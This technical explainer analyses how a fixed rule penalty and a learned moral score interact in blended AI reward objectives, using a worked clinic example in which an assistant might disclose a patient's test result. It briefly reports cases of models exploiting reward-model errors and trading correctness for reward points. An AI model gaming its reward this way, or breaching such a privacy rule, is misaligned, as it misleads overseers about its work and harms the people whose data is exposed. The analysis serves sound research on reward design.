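# Scale mismatch between rule penalties and learned moral scores in blended AI objectives

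## What is added together when a rule penalty and a learned moral score are blended?

A blended objective is a formula that puts a trained model's moral judgment and a written rule into a single number. Developers use such numbers to shape the behavior of an AI system: they train the system toward responses that get a high number, or they have it produce several responses and keep the one with the highest. The formula is

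S − cV

S is the learned moral score, the number a trained model (the scorer) gives to the moral quality of an action or response. V is 1 if the response breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. c is the violation penalty, the fixed number a designer subtracts for a violation. If there are several rules, each has its own penalty.

A person picks the rule penalty c, while training sets the scale of the learned moral score S, and the usual process does nothing to match the two. One term can therefore decide almost every choice even when the formula looks balanced. There is little direct evidence on this formula. Most experiments mix rule-based and learned rewards for things like correct answers, formatting or helpfulness, and only a few include a moral score.

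### The four parts

A clinic's AI assistant might have the rule "Do not disclose a patient's test result to anyone but the patient." People wrote that rule and can read it, argue about it and change it. But a formula can't use a sentence, so something has to check each response against the rule and assign a value of V.

The violation detector checks whether a response breaks the rule. For a rule about formatting, the detector may be a few lines of code that search for a pattern in the text. For a rule about meaning, such as disclosure, it is more likely to be another language model, which can make mistakes. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had models of four sizes check simple statements about a response, such as whether it contains an apology. Average accuracy ranged from about 44% for the smallest model to about 94% for the largest. V is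 therefore also an estimate, even when the rule is precise.

Detectors of this kind usually output a probability, and converting it to 0 or 1 is a design choice. Some evidence for that choice comes from text adventure games. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on examples of everyday morality and had it rate how immoral each possible move in a game was. Whenever the rating passed a fixed threshold, they subtracted 10 from the playing agent's estimate of the move's value. Immoral behavior, measured as the summed severity of bad acts per episode, averaged 1.90, against 3.13 for the same agent without the penalty. When they instead scaled the penalty by the raw probability, with no threshold, immoral behavior averaged 2.42 and the agent made less progress in the games. They attributed this to noise in the moral model. Their setup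 is similar to S − cV but not identical, since the moral model supplies V and the penalty is subtracted from expected game score.

In the same experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues chose a penalty of 10 because it was large enough to amount to a ban. In another version, they subtracted 0.5 from the game reward for each immoral act. With a perfect detector, based on the games' annotations, immorality fell to 0.13 under the ban and to 1.26 under the smaller deduction. The size of the penalty doesn't fully explain that gap, because the ban applied when the agent chose a move, while the deduction affected only what the agent learned afterwards.

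The scorer learns from human judgments, which researchers collect in several forms. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), people gave each action a single morality rating, and an artificial agent learned from those ratings as its reward. *MM-SCALE* (2026) uses average human ratings, from 1 to 5, of how acceptable an action is in a pictured situation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) trains a model to judge which of two responses is more morally reasonable, then uses its output to guide further training. The version trained on machine-generated labels was right 71.3–75.4% of the time, close to the version trained on human labels.

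*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) comes closer to putting a moral score in a sum. Its models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray, and their reward is the game payoff plus 0.5 times a moral-reasoning score from 0 to 4. A language model gives that score, and nobody has checked it against human moral judgments. The sum does not include a rule penalty.

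### A worked case

A relative asks the clinic's assistant for a patient's test result. The rule forbids disclosure. Suppose c = 2 and the assistant drafts four responses, which the scorer rates as below. The numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Learned moral score S | Violation V | Total S − 2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the result | 1.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Help without disclosing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
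| Refuse | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Lecture the relative | −1.1 | 0 | −1.1 |

A scorer that learned from ratings of kind and useful answers could easily give disclosure the top moral score, because the worried relative is in the conversation and the patient isn't. The assistant would disclose if it used S alone. With the penalty, helping without disclosing (for example, by explaining how to get the patient's permission) scores highest, at 0.9.

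The penalty also sets an exchange rate, which is the number of points of learned moral score that offset one violation. In the raw sum, this rate is c. Here c is 2, so a response that breaks the rule needs 2 more points of moral score than one that keeps it to get the same total.

If the developers only want to pick the best of the four drafts, the table is enough. Usually they also want to train the model on these scores, and describing that training takes a few terms from reinforcement learning. The policy is the model's behavior written as the probability of each possible response to a given prompt. The reward is the number a response receives, in this case S − cV. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, computes their rewards, and adjusts the policy to make responses with higher rewards more likely. Trainers commonly subtract another quantity, separate from the rule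 penalty, that grows as the policy moves away from the model they started with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may end up exploiting the reward model's errors.

The advantage of a response is how much better it did than a baseline. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the baseline comes from a group of several responses to the same prompt, such as the four drafts here. The mean of their totals is −0.2. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals spread around that mean, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, or about 0.72. (Some implementations divide the sum of the squared distances by three instead of four, which gives 0.83.) *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) gives the GRPO advantage as the total minus the group mean, divided by the group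 standard deviation plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Helping without disclosing has an advantage of about 1.5, refusing about −0.3 and lecturing about −1.3. Disclosure scores −0.2, which is exactly the mean, so its advantage is zero. Training on this group therefore strongly encourages the helpful answer and strongly discourages the lecture, but has no direct effect on the response that broke the rule. The exact zero is a coincidence of these numbers, but a penalty can be large enough to change which response scores highest and still be too small to discourage the violation.

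### Why designers add them anyway

Rules and judgment fail in different situations. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, lists transparency, predictability and easier detection of violations among the benefits of clear rules, but warns that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) makes a similar case for hybrids in machine ethics, because explicit principles let a system's decisions be justified in terms people understand, while learning from examples can handle the complicated facts of particular cases.

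Rules are also easier to edit. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues found that annotators favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Fixing such a problem in human-labeled data often means relabeling, whereas a designer can rewrite a rule in an afternoon. The system Mu and colleagues built, OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, uses this kind of blend. It adds a weighted set of rule checks to the output of a learned reward model, although that model scores helpfulness, not morality.

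A sum is the simplest way to combine the two, but it lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a weighted sum with one term for correct answers and others for good working habits. The model earned points for good habits whether or not its answer was right, so it could trade correctness away. Any sum allows this kind of trade. In S − cV, a large enough moral score will always outweigh the penalty for a violation, provided the scorer's range goes high enough. Anthropic instead treats its few most serious rules as "hard constraints", things its models should never do, and doesn't weigh them against other goals. Safe RLHF, a method cited in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), is one option between these two approaches. It keeps safety penalties separate from helpfulness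 rewards and balances them through constrained optimization, in which the trainer improves one quantity subject to a limit on another.

### Units, variance and drift

In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe training a medical assistant at Alibaba. Some of their rewards were rule checks worth 0 or 1, and others were the raw outputs of reward models, which vary continuously. They report that when they add such signals directly, those with larger numerical ranges dominate smaller ones that may matter more. They call this "scale mismatch", a term that covers at least three separate problems, and fixing one can leave the others unsolved.

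Unit mismatch means that one point represents different amounts on different scales. If a new scorer ranks the four drafts in the same order but spreads them three times as wide, their scores become 5.4, 2.7, −1.2 and −3.3. With the same rule and c still at 2, disclosure now totals 3.4 and wins. Differences between real moral scores can be far larger than threefold. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) derived scores for the same actions from two text encoders (models that turn sentences into lists of numbers), on a scale where positive means bad. "Kill people" scored 8.95 with an encoder based on BERT and 0.39 with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Across all the actions tested, the BERT scores span about 17 points and the other encoder's less than 1. A penalty of 2 would be about an eighth of the BERT range and more than double the other. These scores came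 from the geometry of text, not human ratings, and nobody was using them as a reward, so they illustrate only how far units can diverge.

Penalties set without regard to the size of the reward have caused problems in actual training. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model trained with positive rewards of typically 0.1 to 0.8 and several small penalties, such as those for repetition and echoing the prompt, which were added together. The model settled into echoing simple text because that was the safest option. Cutting the penalties by 60–75% restored the balance. The paper's details are inconsistent. It gives the original maximum penalty as 0.85 in one place and 2.8 in another, and the repaired setting breaks its own rule of thumb that combined penalties should stay under half of the typical reward. Its general advice to size penalties relative to rewards doesn't depend on those figures.

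Variance mismatch is a difference in how much each term varies among the options being compared. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) A scorer that uses a 1-to-5 scale but gives nearly every response a 4 has little influence on which response wins, whatever its units. A term's coefficient in the formula is its nominal weight. Its effective weight is its actual influence on choices or learning, which depends on spread. In the clinic example, the standard deviations are fairly close, at 1.12 for the moral scores and 0.87 for the penalty term. If all four drafts had followed the rule, the penalty term would have had no spread, and changing c would have had no effect.

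The measurements below come from rewards unrelated to morality. *CorrGRPO* (2026) works through a case in which one reward supplies about 91% of the total's variance. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning symbolic music into programs, notes that high-variance components can dominate the advantage even when the other components have substantial weight. In *Two is better than one* (2026), one reward ran from 0 to 1 and the other depended on the size of the model's vocabulary. Adding them without rescaling let the second reward dominate the training signal by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered. A common fix is z-scoring, which subtracts a term's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) z-scores each reward within the group before adding them.

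Drift, or change over time, can unbalance a formula that was well balanced when it was written. Xu and colleagues report that the mean and variance of the rewards swing drastically early in training, when the policy is changing quickly. In the clinic example, once the assistant has stopped lecturing relatives, the moral scores in each group are less spread out, so the same penalty of 2 is larger relative to that spread. Drift can also come from the scorer, when developers retrain it on new judgments and its outputs settle on a new scale. The penalty in the configuration file is still 2, but a point of moral score may no longer mean what it did when someone chose that number.

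## What does one unit of a learned moral score mean?

Developers often train a scorer on comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the morally better one, without giving a number to either. The numbers come from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(a) − S(b))))

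Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as a's score rises further above b's. Training adjusts the scorer to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

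### The free constant and the fixed unit

The formula uses only the difference between scores. If a developer adds 10 to every score, all the probabilities stay the same, so comparison data cannot show which version is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. This does no harm when a system chooses among drafts for one prompt, because every draft gets the same constant. But it matters if a developer blocks every response that scores below zero or compares scores from different conversations. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong preferences are, notes that scores are meaningfully comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

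One unit of the score has a definite meaning in the model, but the zero point does not. The difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that raters prefer the first, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of raters who prefer it to raters who prefer the second. Each extra point of difference multiplies that ratio by about 2.7.

| Gap in S | Predicted share preferring the higher-scoring response | Odds |
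|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

A violation penalty of 2 therefore works like a supermajority requirement. A response that breaks the rule ties with one that keeps it when the scorer predicts that 88% of raters would prefer the rule-breaking response on moral grounds. In the clinic example, disclosing the result scores 0.9 higher than helping without disclosing, which corresponds to about 71% agreement and is too little to offset the penalty. A designer who chose 2 because it looked moderate may not realize that it sets this threshold.

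The unit depends on an assumption about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one in which the perceived difference in quality varies randomly around the score gap. Bradley–Terry assumes that this variation follows a bell-shaped curve of fixed width, the logistic distribution, and that width sets the unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a different bell curve and lets its width vary with the response. The scores then have no fixed unit, because doubling all the scores and all the widths leaves every prediction unchanged. To recover the unit, the method supplements preferences with the probability that each response's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds.

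Even with the standard model, 88% is a prediction that may be wrong. A scorer is calibrated if the choices it predicts with 88% probability occur 88% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested reward models on RewardBench2, a benchmark in which the model mostly has to pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The test compared predictions with the benchmark's correct answers, not with the share of people who preferred each response, so it can't confirm that a gap of 2 means 88% agreement among raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends calibrating such scores in a separate step before using them for safety gating.

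### Does a larger gap mean a graver wrong?

Designers tend to set larger penalties for worse violations, but a learned score can't be assumed to work the same way. Psychologists tried to measure the seriousness of wrongs by comparison long before reward models existed. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone asked 266 University of Chicago students to judge which offence was more serious in each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. He reasoned that if 90% of people think A is worse than B, but only 55% think B is worse than C, then A and B must be further apart in seriousness than B and C. His unit was the typical error in judging a pair, and he set zero at vagrancy, the offence judged least serious. The scale fitted the data fairly well. For example, it predicted that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did.

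The inference fails when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a polite answer over one that mocks the user's spelling, and 99% prefer a refusal over instructions for poisoning a neighbor. The score gap is 4.6 in both cases. Raters may feel far more strongly about the poisoning, but a choice between two responses doesn't record how strongly they feel.

Data from Trynes (1993), *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, show the problem. Trynes asked 78 New Zealand students and army personnel to compare ten crimes, and excluded one participant for inconsistent answers. Burglary and arson each got 96.1% of the votes against possession and use of cannabis, which would be a gap of 3.2 Bradley–Terry units for both. Yet when participants compared the two directly, 89.6% judged arson worse than burglary. Assault, kidnapping, manslaughter,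 rape and murder all got 100% against cannabis, and a unanimous vote by itself corresponds to an infinite gap.

Trynes left out the unanimous pairs and built the scale from differences between neighboring crimes. With cannabis at zero, burglary scored about 1.6, arson 2.5 and murder 5.4, in units of judgment error. So comparisons can separate grave wrongs from minor ones, provided people compare the wrongs with each other or with a chain of intermediate cases. Reward-model training often lacks that chain because raters compare responses to the same prompt, so no one compares mocking someone's spelling with helping with a poisoning. Any difference between the score gaps for those two wrongs has to come from how the scorer generalizes.

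When raters nearly all agree, the scale also depends on how many of them make mistakes. If one rater in a hundred picks the wrong response by accident, the gap is 4.6, but it drops to 3.9 if two do. Trynes made a similar complaint about an earlier study in which about 2% of participants had apparently rated murder as less serious than receiving stolen goods. Those answers were probably errors, but without them that pair would have had no finite distance.

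Still, disagreement sometimes reflects differences in severity. This is most plausible when raters share a standard, perceive severity with about the same amount of noise in every case, and compare options close enough that some of them will choose differently. A larger difference in harm then produces a larger majority. In a second experiment, Trynes gave 51 people short descriptions of each crime in a more harmful and a less harmful version, varying the economic or physical harm to the victim. The crimes' positions on the scale changed systematically with the amount of harm.

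A shared standard is a strong assumption for moral questions. Thurstone's theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* applies fundamentally to one observer who judges the same pairs repeatedly. In the crime study, he had one answer per person for each pair, and he called the extension from one observer to a group a weak point in his argument. If half the raters firmly believe a response is seriously wrong and the other half firmly believe it is required, the gap between it and the alternative is zero, the same as for two responses that nobody can tell apart.

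Some newer methods try to capture how much better one response is than another. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), which uses role-playing dialogue, notes that ordinary Bradley–Terry training treats all pairs alike even when the difference in quality varies, and proposes a margin that changes from pair to pair. In medical training, Xu and colleagues labeled some responses "clearly better" and others "slightly better" to make their reward model more sensitive to the severity of errors. Labels like these could give a moral scorer information about seriousness that a simple choice between responses leaves out, if raters use them to mark seriousness and not just confidence.

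### What else sets the scale

Careless labeling shrinks the gaps between learned moral scores. If two responses have a gap of 3, about 95% of careful raters prefer the first. If 10% of all labels flip at random, observed agreement drops to about 86%, and the gap that best fits the data is 1.8. A penalty of 2 on the first response now outweighs its moral advantage, which it would not have done with careful labels for the same responses.

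The opposite happens when developers discard disputed cases. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) trained models on about 23,000 ranked pairs to score how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. The score measures well-being, which utilitarians treat as the basis of morality, rather than directly judging right and wrong. One group of workers wrote and ranked the situations, another ranked them again, and the researchers dropped sets with substantial disagreement. This makes sense for a test with clear answers, but it removes the pairs that would have split raters 55 to 45. The remaining data therefore make people look more unanimous than they are, and score gaps no longer measure agreement in the original population.

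Ties cause a similar problem. Xu and colleagues report that experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the medical pairs, which conventional training would discard. They added a loss term for the tied pairs and report a 1–2% improvement in accuracy. However, their printed formula lowers the loss as the scores of two tied responses move apart, when the loss should rise. This may be a misprint.

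Developers also affect the scale through regularization, any method that discourages extreme solutions. Weight decay, a common form, pulls the scorer's parameters toward zero, which tends to narrow the range of its scores. Stronger weight decay can therefore give the rule penalty more influence on the blended objective without changing how the scorer ranks responses.

The length of training matters most when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the scorer's parameters ranks every training pair correctly. The loss on a correctly ranked pair is about 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. Once all the pairs are in the right order, doubling every score always reduces the loss, so no finite set of scores minimizes it.

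Gradient descent trains a model by changing its parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, in this situation, a linear model's weights eventually grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weights settles, so the ranking stabilizes, but their size keeps increasing. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million would roughly double the scores. The result also applies to a linear Bradley–Terry scorer, because its training is logistic regression on the differences between responses.

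Large neural networks are not linear, but Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image classifier. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the overall size of its last-layer weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. Its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on those images more than doubled because it became more confident in its remaining mistakes. If a moral scorer behaved the same way, a developer who watched only its accuracy would see improvement and might miss that a fixed penalty now counted about half as much relative to the scores. Contradictory labels, regularization and early stopping all limit this growth, but with early stopping the scale depends partly on when the developer stopped training.

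### Scorers with other outputs

Some scorers don't use Bradley–Terry. Some output the probability that an action is acceptable, and some predict the rating a person would give on a questionnaire from 1 to 7. Others are language-model judges, which are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions to grade a response. A penalty of 2 has a different effect on each of these scales.

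| Output | Meaning of one unit | Effect of c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score | One step in the log-odds of agreement | Breaking the rule needs 88% predicted support to break even |
| Probability from 0 to 1 | The whole range, from certainly unacceptable to certainly acceptable | No moral score can offset a violation |
| Predicted rating from 1 to 7 | One step on the questionnaire | Two steps offset a violation |
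| Judge's grade from 0 to 10 | One step on the scale in its instructions | A fifth of the range offsets a violation |

Probabilities compress differences near 0 and 1. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the objective, though it is a step of 0.7 in log-odds. Probabilities also tend to measure confidence rather than severity, so a classifier can assign theft and murder the same probability of being wrong. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) makes a related distinction when using the dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues. It treats pleasantness as a ranking task but everyday moral judgment as yes-or-no classification, because the data was labeled that way.

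With a rating scale, people at least judge degree. But the steps may not be equal, since the move from 1 to 2 might represent a much larger moral difference than the move from 4 to 5. Averaging can also hide a split among raters. Grades from a language-model judge also depend on how the instructions are worded.

Scores learned from a judge's comparisons again have a free constant. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) uses a judge that compares documents only within the same search query, so each query has its own scale. The method aligns these scales using criteria that a document can pass or fail. The common scale can still be stretched or shifted without changing any predicted pass rate, as long as the criteria are adjusted to match, so the method sets the unit and zero point by convention.

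### The same ranking can give a different trade-off

Hendrycks and colleagues judged their pleasantness scorer by how often it ranked two situations correctly. They didn't train it to predict numerical ratings, partly because utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the choices it implies. But in a blended objective, a designer who multiplies the score has to multiply the penalty by the same number to keep the same choices.

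A curved transformation is harder to undo. Suppose each score S in the clinic example becomes exp(S). Disclosing goes from 1.8 to 6.0, and helping without disclosing goes from 0.9 to 2.5. All four drafts keep their order, so any test of ranking accuracy would give the same result. But after subtracting 2 for the violation, disclosing scores 4.0 and wins, whereas it lost under the original scores. No single new penalty can restore the old trade-off in every case, because the transformation stretches the top of the scale much more than the bottom.

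Ranking accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is fit for a blended objective, because it measures whether the scorer puts responses in the right order, while the trade-off with a fixed penalty depends on how far apart the scores are.

### Scores that add up over time

So far the scorer has rated each response once. An agent that acts over many steps may receive a moral score at every step but be penalized for a violation only once, when it happens. The two terms then cover different lengths of time, so the written penalty no longer shows how many units of moral score offset one violation.

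Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% as much as the same reward now, and a reward 100 steps away for about 37%. If an agent gains an extra s at every step, starting now and continuing indefinitely, the total is

s + γs + γ²s + … = s / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99, a gain of s at every step has a discounted total of 100s. A gain of only 0.02 per step is therefore worth 2, enough to offset one violation with a penalty of 2. In Bradley–Terry terms, a gap of 0.02 means that raters split 50.5% to 49.5%. To offset the same violation, a gain at a single step would have to be 2, which corresponds to a split of 88% to 12%.

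The result depends heavily on γ and on the number of steps. At γ = 0.9 the agent needs a gain of 0.2 per step, while at γ = 0.999 a gain of 0.002 is enough. If the gain lasts only 100 steps at γ = 0.99, it adds up to about 1.27, and the penalty still outweighs it. Applying the penalty at every step of the violation would bring the exchange rate back to 2, provided the gain lasts just as long. For disclosure of a test result, the designer would have to decide whether the violation ends when the message is sent or continues while someone else has the information, which the rule as written may not specify.

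The free constant can also change which route has the higher total score. Suppose an agent can finish a task in 4 steps with a score of 0.5 each, or in 10 steps with a score of 0.1 each. Without discounting, the totals are 2 and 1, so the short route scores higher. Adding 1 to every score changes nothing in Bradley–Terry training, but the totals become 6 and 11. The long route now scores higher only because the constant is added 10 times instead of 4.

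The constant can also make breaking a rule increase the total score. If typical scores happen to be around +0.5, breaking a rule to prolong an episode by ten steps adds about 5 points and incurs a penalty of only 2. If they are around −0.5, breaking a rule to end the episode ten steps early avoids a loss of about 5 points for the same penalty. Making all episodes the same length prevents this, because the constant is then added equally often in each. Scoring only the finished episode also works. A designer who needs a score at every step can instead subtract the score of a fixed reference response to the same prompt, which cancels the constant.

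## When does the penalty decide, and when does the score?

Suppose a system has to choose between a response that breaks a rule and one that keeps it. The first has a total of S(violating) − c and the second a total of S(compliant), so the violation wins when

S(violating) − S(compliant) > c

The left side is the violation's score advantage, ΔS. In the clinic example, disclosing the test result scores 0.9 higher than helping without disclosing, so any penalty above 0.9 changes which response wins. With more than two responses, ΔS is the highest score among those that break the rule minus the highest score among those that keep it.

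How often violations win depends on how ΔS varies from prompt to prompt. If ΔS is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, violations win on a fraction 1 − Φ(c/σ) of prompts, where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. In this table, c is always 2.

| σ | Penalty in standard deviations | Prompts where the violation wins |
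|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 30.9% |

Violations become about 13 times as common from the first row to the last, even though the penalty stays the same. Only the ratio of c to σ matters here, so raising the penalty to 8 when σ = 4 would bring the violation rate back to 2.3%.

A developer can easily measure the wrong σ. The table uses the spread of differences between responses to the same prompt, which can be much smaller than the spread of all the scores. A scorer's outputs might have a standard deviation of 4 across thousands of conversations, mostly because some conversations concern more serious matters than others. If σ for responses to the same prompt is 0.5, a penalty of 2 is four standard deviations, and violations win on about 0.003% of prompts. A developer who used the overall figure of 4 would expect violations to win on nearly a third of prompts.

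How often violations win also depends on the other assumptions. If violating responses score 0.9 higher on average, as disclosure does in the clinic example, they win on 13.6% of prompts at σ = 1, up from 2.3%. Rare extreme scores can also overcome a large penalty. At σ = 1 and c = 4, violations win on 0.003% of prompts under a normal distribution and 0.17% under a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation but heavier tails. Violations also win more often when the system writes more rule-breaking drafts. With ten such drafts, whose advantages over the best compliant draft vary independently with σ = 1, at least one advantage exceeds a penalty of 2 on about 21% of prompts.

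### The penalty's share of the variance

Another way to measure the penalty's influence is to ask how much of the variation in the totals comes from it. V is either 0 or 1, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the violation rate. The variance of the total is

Var(S − cV) = Var(S) + c²p(1 − p) − 2c·Cov(S, V)

The covariance, Cov(S, V), is positive if responses that break the rule tend to get higher moral scores and negative if they tend to get lower ones. Suppose the covariance is zero, the variance of the moral scores is 1, and c is 2.

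| Violation rate p | Variance from the penalty | Penalty's share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 16% |

The penalty's share is largest when half the responses break the rule. It falls to zero when all or none of them do, because the penalty then shifts every total by the same amount.

A small share can mean that the penalty has already worked. The policy may have broken the rule often at first and then learned to avoid it, leaving few violations to penalize. But a small share can also mean that the penalty is too small to matter. If half the responses break the rule and the moral scores have a standard deviation of 2.3, the penalty's share is 16%, the same as in the table's second row, where the policy breaks the rule a tenth as often.

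A developer needs the violation rate and its history to tell the two cases apart. Setting c to 0, choosing the winners again and counting how many change also helps. The developer should do this with responses from the starting policy, because a policy that has learned the rule rarely breaks it.

An average share also hides differences between groups. If 5% of responses break the rule and training uses groups of eight, about two-thirds of the groups contain no violation, so the penalty has no influence on them. In a group with exactly one violation, the penalty's share is about 30%, assuming the moral scores in that group still have a variance of 1.

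### Nominal and effective weights

Test designers faced the same problem decades ago. Suppose a school adds the marks from a mathematics exam and an essay, both out of 100, so that their nominal weights are equal. If mathematics marks have a standard deviation of 15, essay marks have a standard deviation of 5, and the two are uncorrelated, mathematics supplies 90% of the variance in the total and largely determines who comes top.

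Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the phrase "effective weight" to work on combining test scores by Stanley and Wang (1968) and Wang and Stanley (1970). In that work, a term's effective weight is the covariance of the weighted term (the term times its coefficient) with the total, divided by the variance of the total. If the terms are uncorrelated, this is the variance share in the table above.

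Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who averages three indicators with equal weights: publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have a variance of 7 and the others have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated, the squared correlation with the average is 7/9 for publications and 1/9 for each of the others. Publications therefore count seven times as much. (The paper prints 1/63 and a ratio of 49, apparently a slip, since the three values should add up to 1.)

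Equal variances don't guarantee equal influence either. In a second version, the dean gives all three indicators a variance of 1, but teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7. By the same measure, teaching and administrative work each have almost three times the influence of publications, because a professor who does well on one tends to gain from both.

Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, proved that a component's unique contribution to the variance has an unambiguous definition only if the components are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, Wang and Stanley's formula splits the shared part evenly. That part is large in the clinic example because the response that breaks the rule also has the highest moral score. At c = 2, the moral scores contribute 1.27 to the variance and the penalty contributes 0.75,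 but the covariance subtracts 1.50. The next table applies the formula to the four drafts with different penalties.

| Penalty c | Total for disclosing | Winning response | Effective weight of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | Disclose the result | −15% |
| 1 | 0.8 | Help without disclosing | −27% |
| 2 | −0.2 | Help without disclosing | 0% |
| 3 | −1.2 | Help without disclosing | 80% |

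The penalty changes the winner at both c = 1 and c = 2, but its effective weight is negative at c = 1 and zero at c = 2. Although Paruolo and colleagues object that a quantity that can be negative isn't really a share of the variance, the sign is informative in a blended objective. The weight is negative when responses that break the rule still have a higher average total than those that keep it. At c = 1, disclosure comes second, but its total is well above the group mean, so GRPO would give it an advantage of about 0.9 and make it more likely.

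The effective weight therefore describes the pressure on violations during training better than it describes the final choice. A developer who picks the best of several drafts should look at ΔS and c.

Paruolo and colleagues also checked six published indexes. They measured each term's influence as the average fraction by which the total's variance would fall if that term were held fixed, which can't be negative. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries, the four indicators had nominal weights from 11% to 33% but roughly equal influence, because countries that did well on one usually did well on the others. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same nominal weight, but fixing one would have cut the variance by about two-thirds and fixing the other by a tenth or less, because of negative correlation between components.

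They conclude that the weights in a sum measure substitutability, meaning how much of one term makes up for a loss in another, and that people mistake these weights for measures of importance. The violation penalty c is such a weight. It sets how much moral score makes up for a violation, but a designer can't tell from c alone how much the rule will influence behavior.

### Why a weight needs a range

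Decision analysts, who help people choose between options judged on several criteria, reached a similar conclusion. Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to make up for doing less well on another. "The rule matters twice as much as the moral score" doesn't specify such a trade-off, because it doesn't include an amount of moral score. The penalty c should be 5.8 if the statement means twice the gap between the best and worst of the clinic's four drafts, but 2 if it means twice one point.

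Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) state in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* that the greater the range of outcomes on a criterion, the greater its weight has to be. This rule applies when each criterion is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is common practice. To keep the original exchange rate, the rescaled moral score needs a weight of 3 if the available drafts differ by up to 3 points of moral score, and a weight of 6 if they differ by up to 6.

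The raw penalty, c, should stay the same if the range of scores widens because the new drafts vary more in moral quality than the old ones. If the range widens only because the scorer's units have changed, c has to change in proportion. A histogram of the scores could look identical in both cases.

People are poor at making these adjustments. In von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments, participants changed their weights less than the theory required when the range changed. This happened with both methods they tested, although the bias was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when participants stated ratios directly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) describes two experiments that compared three methods:

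- Participants who rated importance directly did not adjust for the range at all.
- Participants who compared swings, or moves from the worst to the best outcome on each criterion, adjusted too little.
- Participants who judged explicit trade-offs also adjusted too little.

Direct ratings have been criticized for ignoring the range of the alternatives. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, offer a possible defense. Their two experiments suggested that people have a plausible range in mind and reasonably refuse to change their weights after a trivial change in the options. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges.

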